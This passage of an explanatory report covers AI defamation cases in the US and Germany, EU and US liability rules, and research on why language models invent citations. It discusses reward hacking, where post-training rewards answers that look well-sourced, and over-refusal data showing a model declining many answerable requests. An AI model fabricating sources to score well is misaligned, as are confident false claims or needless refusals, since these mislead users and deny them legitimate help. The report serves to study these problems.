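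Kahana proposes a compromise between a ban and no rule at all, in which an outside body would certify legal AI systems that refuse to give conclusions about a user's own case, keep records of how they reached their answers, and disclose what information they lack about the court and jurisdiction. Developers of certified systems would gain some protection from lawsuits. The proposal is more precise than the current statutes, but the refusals would make a chatbot much less useful to people without a lawyer, who usually want to know about their own case.

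*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a narrower bill that New York legislators were considering when Nippon sued. The bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Chatbots could presumably still help with legal questions if they did not claim to be lawyers. Users would gain a legal claim they now mostly lack, but the bill as described would give none to a user's opponent, such as Nippon. It also might not cover a chatbot that says it is not a lawyer and then invents a case.

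## When is an AI company liable for false statements its model makes about people?

An AI company can be liable for a false statement its model makes about a person or a business, but so far the outcome depends heavily on the country. German courts have ordered Google to stop repeating false statements in its AI search answers, and the court in Munich did so without considering whether Google was at fault. In the United States, claimants must prove fault, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the best-known case in May 2025. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's statement, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The claimants are the people a model describes, who may never have used it or accepted its terms.

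### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists the elements under her state's law. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant, reach somebody else who can understand it as defamatory, and cause injury. Lawyers say a statement is "published" once somebody else receives it, so one reader is enough. Publication can still be an obstacle because chatbot conversations are private. Many people discover a falsehood by asking about themselves, and a statement that only its subject has read is not published.

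American claimants must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which a 1964 Supreme Court decision defined as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was.

These tests assume that a person wrote or approved the statement. If a newspaper calls somebody a thief, a court can ask what the reporter knew and whether the editor checked. When a chatbot makes the same accusation, usually nobody at the company sees it before the user does, and the model has no state of mind that the law recognises. A claimant against an organisation must show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Claimants therefore look to what the company's staff did when they built and tested the model, or after someone told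 them about the error.

### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why a social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post. But under the law, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. If a chatbot invents a criminal record, nobody else supplied it, so the company appears to have created it at least in part.

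A company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. This argument is plausible when an AI summary repeats a false sentence from a web page, but much less plausible when the summary contains a claim found in none of its sources. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI.

Courts have had few chances to decide whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. Google did not cite Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck*. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have expressly excluded generative AI from the immunity, but Congress did not pass it.

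### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

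Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, summarised in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. A notice below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing by OpenAI. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that ChatGPT had also told Riehl it could not open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he did not believe this answer.

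The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would sometimes invent facts. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. As a public figure, Walters also needed to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut him.

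The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no harm. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and Cason would not presume damage without actual malice.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the case was too weak to give much guidance about stronger ones. It also points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which a court then judges it. Riehl's disbelief is a good reason for the result. The warnings are a weaker reason, because a general warning does not identify which sentence is false, and someone who knew less about the foundation could easily have believed the claim. General efforts to reduce errors also do not excuse a company that has been told about a particular error and leaves it in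 place.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google did this. His lawsuit lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted several women, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and shot a man in the leg. He had complained publicly about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, in 2023 and 2024, and says Google's legal department then received two letters from him, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

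Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At that stage a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's account and asks only whether he could possibly win, so she did not decide whether any of it was true.

Starbuck's evidence includes output in which, he says, Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The first admission would help prove actual malice, and the second would help prove publication. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the AI on these points while complaining that it constantly lied about him. Adams called the theory "sensational" but thought the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. She left the matter for discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence.

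Discovery is very unlikely to support the theory. A language model produces likely text whether it is describing Starbuck or its own design. Unless Google had trained it on internal plans or connected it to records of other users' conversations, it had no information about either. The exact number of users does not show that the admission is true, since the invented cases in *Mata* had exact page numbers. A leading question can also produce this kind of admission, and Google suggested that someone had manipulated the chatbot into making it.

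The letters are better evidence because they could show what people at Google knew. But nobody has filed them with the court, so it is unclear which statements they mentioned. Starbuck will have to show that the letters reached the staff responsible for the AI's answers, and that those staff could have acted but did not. He will also have to find people who read the AI's statements about him. Two people asked him about the accusations in 2025, but he has not identified them.

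Google relied on *Walters*, the Georgia case, and on its own warnings to users. Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had decided it after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl had seen. Nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also differs from the law Cason applied, because it does not require a claimant to prove that a reader believed the statement.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

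Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. In September 2024 its staff found an AI summary in Google's search results that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to the company's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the summary cited four web pages, none of which reported a lawsuit against the company. One of the pages was a press release in which the attorney general named ten other defendants. Google's search box also suggested adding the word "lawsuit" to the company's name.

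Customers believed the summary. One cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 and quoted the AI's wording about hidden fees, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A non-profit dropped projects worth about $174,000. Wolf River has documented about $388,000 in cancelled contracts but is seeking more than $110 million. It says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 alone. The larger figures will be much harder to prove, because a customer who reads the summary and never calls leaves no record.

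Wolf River probably counts as a private claimant, in which case it would need to prove only negligence. It would still have to identify what Google should have done, which Walters failed to do in his own case. It could argue that Google should have checked whether the pages cited in the summary mentioned a lawsuit against Wolf River. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem, but a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the false claim.

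Wolf River sued Google in state court in March 2025, and the case moved to federal court that June. In November 2025 a federal judge was still considering whether to send it back, and no court seems to have ruled since then on whether Google is liable. Nina Brown, a media law professor quoted by PPC Land, expects companies to settle the cases they might lose. Such settlements leave the law unclear for everyone else. Starbuck's earlier dispute with Meta ended in a settlement in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser.

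### The Munich ruling

The German case began in almost the same way. In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing business together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's search box had suggested. The AI Overview, a summary Google displays with its search results, began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as directory listings, based on phone calls that had never taken place. The first source it linked was a law firm's warning about a different company.

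The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a subsidiary. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. The order is an interim injunction, a temporary ban available before a full trial.

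*A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for an unlawful statement. Courts had long treated search engines as indirectly responsible for the pages they list, so a search engine had to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The rule was lenient because nobody can use the internet sensibly without search engines, and because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and so cannot easily find out what is true.

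The Munich court held that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can search the web without them, and Google can compare a summary with the pages it is based on without contacting anyone. The court also considered the summary Google's own statement, because the AI had written it in new words, organised it under its own headings and added connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible for those connections, the publisher could not sue anyone over them. Because the summary was Google's own statement, the court also refused Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's content.

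Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

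Google had to show that the most damaging claims were true, and customer complaints on review sites were not enough to do so. The publisher lost on two points, one of them a claim that it worked with a debt collection company. The court did not think this claim damaging enough to require proof from Google, and the publisher had not shown that it was false. The summary had since changed, but this made no difference because Google had not signed a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its system would produce the claims again.

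### How far the German rule goes

The ruling has two limits. German courts can ban a false statement without finding fault, but they generally award damages only for intent or negligence, and the publisher had not asked for damages. The publisher had also complained twice, so the court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains. A company that corrected its summaries promptly after a complaint might therefore still avoid an injunction.

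Google said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, it said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. No appeal decision seems to have been published.

Other German courts have held that Google can be liable. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because the summary was not false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. In autumn 2026 a court in Aachen banned false answers about a doctor in AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode"), reports that AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to the doctor. He complained the day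 he found out, and Google replied that it would take no action.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of the technology. A perfume maker had complained that AI summaries compared its products with cheap imitations. The court held that Google merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content and did not steer what the summaries said (Beckmann 2026, *LG Berlin II*). The two decisions are compatible because the Berlin case was a trademark case, in which the perfume maker had to show that Google had used the brand in its own commercial communication. But Google could quote the Berlin court's description of the technology in its appeal.

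### Why warnings helped in Georgia but not in Munich

| | Walters | Starbuck | Munich publisher | Wolf River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appeared | Private chat | Google's AI tools | Search summary | Search summary |
| Fault required | Actual malice | Actual malice | None for a ban | Negligence, if a private claimant |
| Did readers believe it? | The only reader did not | Two unnamed people asked him about it | Proof not required | Customers cancelled contracts |
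| Did warnings help the company? | Yes | Not yet decided | No | Not yet decided |
| Result | OpenAI won | Case continues | Temporary ban | No known ruling on liability |

The contrast comes partly from the facts. Riehl saw the warnings, had other reasons to doubt the answer and did not act on it. A person who searches for a publisher gets a finished answer at the top of the page, and the Munich court observed that the summary in its case gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning inside the summary would have protected Google from liability, but its reasoning suggests that it would not have.

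The courts were also considering different remedies. Walters wanted damages, which American law makes hard to win in order to protect free speech, while the publisher wanted the statements to stop. The Munich court gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's convictions and the service was mainly a business activity.

The Munich approach is fairer to the person described. A warning protects readers, who can decide to check, but it doesn't help Wolf River if a customer reads the warning and buys from a competitor to be safe. Cason's concern about strict liability is reasonable when a claimant demands millions of dollars for an error nobody could have prevented, but much weaker against an order to stop repeating a statement the company knows is false.

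### How a company can reduce its risk

Under the Georgia approach, a company should put its warnings where users will see them and keep records of its work on reducing errors. Specific warnings protect a company more than general ones, and ChatGPT's statement that it could not open Riehl's link helped OpenAI. Hidden warnings offer less protection. Wolf River complains that Google's disclaimer appeared only after a user clicked "Show more" and did not say the summary might be false.

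*Starbuck* gives companies a reason to take complaints seriously, because a letter that only the company's lawyers see can later become evidence that the company knew about a falsehood and ignored it. It is safer to pass each complaint to someone who can change the system's answers, and to record what that person did.

In Germany, a company has to prevent or correct false claims in the summary itself. It could use software to check that each damaging claim appears in the linked source and is about the right person, or show only ordinary links when a search combines a name with a word like "scam". After a complaint, it should compare the summary with its sources, correct any errors quickly and, if necessary, sign a binding promise not to repeat the false claim.

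Keeping that promise is technically difficult, because a model can make the same accusation in many ways. Blocking a person's name is simpler, but it also suppresses true information and affects everyone else with the same name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison for bribery.

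### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new directive on defective products applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A person harmed by a product must prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

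These rules would help with many of the problems in the American cases, but they cover only certain kinds of damage:

- death and physical injury, as well as medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

If an AI agent deleted someone's private photographs, that person could therefore have a claim. The directive does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, such as a lawyer's fine for citing an invented case. Companies, such as the Munich publisher, cannot claim under it.

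A person falsely described as a murderer might try to claim compensation under the directive for diagnosed depression. In 2025 a Google AI summary falsely described an illustrator as a murderer after the illustrator's name had appeared with a newspaper story on a child's killing, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). But according to the directive's introduction, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court rejected a claim by a reader who injured her skin by following a newspaper's bad health tip. The court held that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper defective. An AI company would probably argue that its model's answers are information too. A claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced them. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

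The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims against AI companies under national law. It decided to withdraw the proposal in 2025.

### Complaints over false personal data

Individuals can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand that an organisation correct or erase false data about them. A person can complain to a data protection authority free of charge, without proving fault or financial loss, and the authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious violations. Only individuals have these rights, so the Munich court could not apply them to the publisher.

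The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two GDPR complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said that it could block the information but not correct it. The second, in March 2025, supported a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, and included true details such as his home town. He would struggle to sue for defamation in America unless someone else had received the same answer, but the GDPR does not require publication. noyb also argued that warning users about possible mistakes does not remove the duty to be accurate, and the Munich court later took a similar view of search summaries.

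Neither complaint seems to have led to a published final decision. It is also unclear what it would mean to correct a language model, which has no entry for each person that staff could edit. A company can filter the output or let the model search the web, but the false association may remain in the model.

### American bills on developer liability

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. As introduced, the bill covers financial and reputational injury, so it would apply to much of the harm that the European directive leaves out. A claimant such as Wolf River could then argue that Google's system was defectively designed instead of focusing on its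 employees' state of mind.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers when professionals such as lawyers and doctors use their tools for clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, including known limits. The professional would remain responsible for the advice, which is roughly how judges already treat lawyers who file invented cases. The bill would put that into federal law, but it would also make it harder for the lawyer or client to recover losses from the developer. Congress has not passed either bill.

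## Why do models invent citations, and what training reduces it?

Language models invent citations because they learn the format of references much better than which references exist, and because most tests reward guessing more than answering "I don't know". Developers can reduce the problem by letting models search, checking citations before the user sees them, and rewarding models for abstaining when uncertain. None of these methods establishes whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. The best models of late 2026 rarely invent a reference when they can choose what to cite, but models from earlier that year often invented one when researchers asked for a reference for a particular passage.

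### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the most influential explanation. It traces hallucinations to both main stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would make errors even if every document were correct. To write only true statements, a model would have to tell them from false ones, and sometimes the training text gives it no way to do so. For example, a model easily learns the form of a legal citation, but the name of a little-known case gives no clue to its page number. If the training text mentions the case only once or twice, a wrong number can look as likely as the right one.

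Errors are not inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make none. Post-training, which turns the raw text predictor into an assistant, could teach a model to say this when it is unsure. But most tests that developers use to compare models give credit only for right answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses ranks higher than one that admits it doesn't know, so developers who want good rankings end up with models that guess.

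### A scoring rule that makes honesty pay

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. The test states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence, c, exceeds the threshold, t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain and score 0. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would average 0.6 points.

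| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The test instructions have to include the confidence threshold. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* quotes a sample instruction that begins "Answer only if you are >75% confident". In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the co-author Santosh Vempala described the aim as "behavioral calibration", meaning that a model abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold for that context. A legal research tool could have a higher threshold than a brainstorming program.

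Kalai and colleagues want to add this scoring to the established tests rather than create a separate test for hallucinations, which would do little good if the most widely followed leaderboards still rewarded guesses.

The arithmetic is sound but hard to apply to citations. An exam question has a known answer, while a sentence in a brief may have many suitable sources or none. A model also needs some usable measure of its own confidence. And the argument shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual scoring, not that the scoring causes fake citations.

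### Does post-training cause fake citations?

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence that models invent citations because of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Their developers had released versions from before and after each stage of post-training, so he could compare the same model across stages.

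He wrote 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. For the rarely cited sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. The first figure was low because the models hardly cited anything before post-training. One model produced a citation in 5.3% of its answers before post-training, compared with 76% after it.

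The clearer result came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in models without post-training. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. That gap shrank to 41.5 points when he added three more models, including one without post-training that also fabricated more when asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained models' rate only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase.

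The rise was about as steep for well-known sources as for rarely cited ones, contrary to one of Naboulsi's predictions. He expected that if models fabricate because training rewards it, the rise would be steepest for rarely cited sources, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. A simpler explanation also fits his results: post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to supply two citations supplies two, whether real or invented.

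The timing gives this explanation some support. Compared with the untrained models, the odds of a fabrication were about 10 times higher after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and about 17 times higher after the later stages, which use preferences or rewards. Most of the increase came before any reward was used, but rewards could still sustain the habit. Naboulsi built a simple judge that looked only at the surface of citations, not at whether they existed. It scored post-trained answers higher in 86% of comparisons, almost entirely because they cited more. His conclusion was "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require changing the reward during training.

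The absolute rates are rough, because an AI judge decided which of the doubtful citations were fake. Naboulsi checked 60 citations that the judge had called fabricated and found it was wrong about 12. These errors matter less for the comparison between prompts, because the difference is very large.

Commercial systems may behave similarly. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic documents generated with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking a chatbot for ten sources is riskier than asking for however many it can give with high confidence. In Naboulsi's experiment, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% when the models were told that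 admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

### What models do when the right authority is missing

Lawyers often want a case that supports a point no court has made. Demir simulated this with a multiple-choice test built from American court opinions. Each question gives a passage that cites a case, and the model chooses that case's holding (what the court decided) from five options. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and added a sixth option, "none of these".

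All six generative models often chose a holding when none was right. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 38% of those questions and OpenAI's old GPT-4o-mini in 86%, with the other four in between. Most of the six were small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and Demir ran those with adjustable reasoning at the lowest setting above none. We therefore can't infer much from the results about the strongest models when they have time to reason. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) suggests that more reasoning helps with references. But Demir cites earlier tests in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.

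The most cautious system, Jev, also rejected more right answers than any generative model. Jev is one of the decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. It chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the questions that had no right one, but it answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have one. Every generative model gave that answer in fewer than 8% of those questions.

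That may suit a lawyer who would rather do some needless searching than risk a sanction. But a research tool that misses a quarter of the authorities available to it will annoy its users, and some will switch to one that guesses.

### Are invented references a thing of the past?

In late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) said that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), published earlier that month, supports this. They repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original experiments, from 2023, ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews, and 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced a fake, though some other models still did. In a blog post about the work, also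 titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the best current models as "at or approaching zero".

Queen and Zou list the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so models could still invent about one citation in nine under that label. Their results for the two named models are much stronger evidence than the label.

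A study from two months earlier seems to contradict them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who also ran the *Lancet* audit of fake references, tested 26 models without web search. They gave each model passages from published papers with one reference removed and asked for the missing reference in full. Of more than 24,000 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

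Many references to real papers had wrong details. The team called a reference verifiable if the title was real and at least one identifier led to that paper. Only about half of these references had a correct author list. In the rest, the model usually gave the correct first author and made up the others. Models that found real papers equally often could differ greatly in how accurately they cited them.

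| Model | Verifiable references | Authors right, among verifiable references | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

The two studies gave the models very different tasks. Queen and Zou asked for short literature reviews, in which a model can choose the papers it knows best. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference for one point in one passage, complete with an identifier. In 50 of their 69 passages, the reference they had removed was a fake from the published literature, so a real paper that fitted may not always have existed. Queen and Zou class hallucinations in niche subjects as only "weakened", which is compatible with this difference. The newest model in Topaz's test also came out earlier, in May 2026, four months before the newest in Queen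 and Zou's.

Error rates for older models also depend on the task. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 51% of GPT-5's citations were invalid, with rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models. In the legal drafting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1, a closely related model, got less than 7% wrong. That test began with GPT-3.5, which got around 25% wrong, and ended in late 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026. But GPT-5.1 did worse than the best model from mid-2024, so newer models aren't always more accurate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found the same for small models. The rate of fake citations fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

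The headline is therefore about right for the best models on easy requests, but too optimistic for small models and obscure subjects. Many of the people taken to court over fabrications used ordinary chatbots, and all eight models that Liu and colleagues tested had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. Even if a model invents only one reference in a hundred, a paper with fifty references has about a 40% chance of containing at least one fake.

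### What search and checking fix

Search helps when the model lacks the information, because the model can work from a real record instead of its memory, but search does not guarantee a correct citation. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues found errors in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal research tools that searched case law before answering. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations. The figures do not describe the tools on sale in late 2026. *GhostCite* found that online search had no consistent effect on the rate of invalid citations across the models it tested.

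One reason is that a model can retrieve the right record and then miscopy it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database does not prevent this. Claude made this kind of error when it garbled a citation for Anthropic's lawyers. Topaz and colleagues recommend that the database supply the whole reference. The model would only choose the paper, and ordinary software would paste in the authors, title and page numbers, as reference managers do. This would prevent most copying errors.

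A developer can also build a citation check into the product, so that software looks up every reference before the user sees it. This catches most sources that don't exist, but like the checkers lawyers use, it also flags genuine cases that are missing from its database. The user learns something useful if the product then deletes the sentence or says that it found no source. But if the product looks for a real source to replace the fake, it is fitting a citation to a claim it had already made without one.

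### What rewards for abstention fix

A developer can discourage guessing directly by rewarding abstention. With the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues as the training reward, a model gains by declining to answer whenever it is probably wrong. This is useful even without a database, and for questions that no database can answer.

It is hard to train a model to abstain only when it should. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 examples, some of which had no correct holding among the options. Before training, the model answered "none of these" on 58% of the questions that did have a correct holding. Training on the correct answers cut this to 7%, but the model then picked a holding on 38% of the questions where none was correct, up from 22%. When Demir instead trained it to copy Jev's probabilities, it wrongly abstained on 25% of the questions with a correct holding and wrongly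 picked a holding on 31% of those without one. The choice of training target therefore strongly affects how often the model makes each error.

A low fabrication rate can mislead when a model declines many requests. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%.

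We can compare the two models using the 3-point penalty, counting any real paper as correct. Out of 100 requests, Opus 4.8 would name about 38 real papers and 10 fakes, for a score of 38 − 3 × 10 = 8. Sonnet 4.5 would name at least 84 real papers and 13 fakes, for a score of at least 84 − 3 × 13 = 45. Opus 4.8 would score higher only with a much larger penalty. It is still safer for someone who will not check the references, because about half its responses warned users that it could not supply a reliable one. But it seems to have declined many requests it could have answered correctly.

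According to The Decoder, OpenAI also designed a small version of GPT-5 to admit uncertainty much more often than its predecessor, o4-mini, and wants future models to use outside tools, ask for help or stop when they are unsure.

### What training to admit errors fixes

A model can also learn to report its mistakes after it has answered. For example, a developer could ask for a separate report on each answer and reward the report only for accuracy, so that admitting to a fake citation never lowers the score. This does not prevent fake citations, but it could warn users before they rely on one.

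It works only if the model has internal information that distinguishes fake citations from real ones, and Naboulsi found signs of this in an 8-billion-parameter model. He trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it wrote citations, then tested it on citations from other questions. Given one fake and one real citation, the classifier picked out the fake about 89% of the time. A similar classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. A model trained to report its general factual errors may therefore not reliably report its fake citations.

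The result does not show that the model "knows" a citation is fake in any ordinary sense, and a model's admission can be as false as the answer it describes. The confessions that Robby Starbuck obtained from Google's AI are a reason not to treat a model's account of itself as evidence. When a model reports "I could not confirm this reference", the report is useful because someone can check the reference, even if the model is wrong about why it wrote it.

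### Why a real source may still not support the claim

All these methods work best for establishing whether a source exists. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models can tell if a source supports the claim, which is harder. Verma altered some of the citations in passages of legal writing, then gave 14 model configurations each passage with the text of the cited source. When the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they detected it only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

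The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the same topic, even if it did not support the sentence. Reasoning helped somewhat, but GPT-5.4 at a high setting still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18% in briefs. When told to check the cited page, models caught more errors but also rejected more good citations. A wrong page is less serious than a wrong case, since the right passage may be elsewhere in the opinion.

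This limits what training can achieve. Search can find a relevant case that decides the point the other way. A model can also misread a source and still be confident about it, so it will neither abstain nor admit an error. To reward well-supported citations, a developer needs a grader that reads each source and correctly judges whether it supports the claim, which is slow for people and, on Verma's evidence, unreliable for AI.

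Checking only whether the source exists takes much less work, but a model trained that way could get full reward for citing famous cases that have little to do with the question, as the imaginary tool does when it answers everything with *Brown v. Board of Education*.

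## Do sanctions and lawsuits give developers a reason to train more honest models?

Sanctions and lawsuits so far give developers only a weak reason to reduce fabrications. A penalty on a lawyer affects a developer only if it changes which tools people buy or what they will pay. Lawsuits reach developers directly, but the product changes that seem to have followed are mostly filters and corrections to particular answers. No developer seems to have said publicly that a court penalty, a lost customer or a lawsuit led it to change how it trains models to handle uncertainty.

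### The cheapest cost avoider

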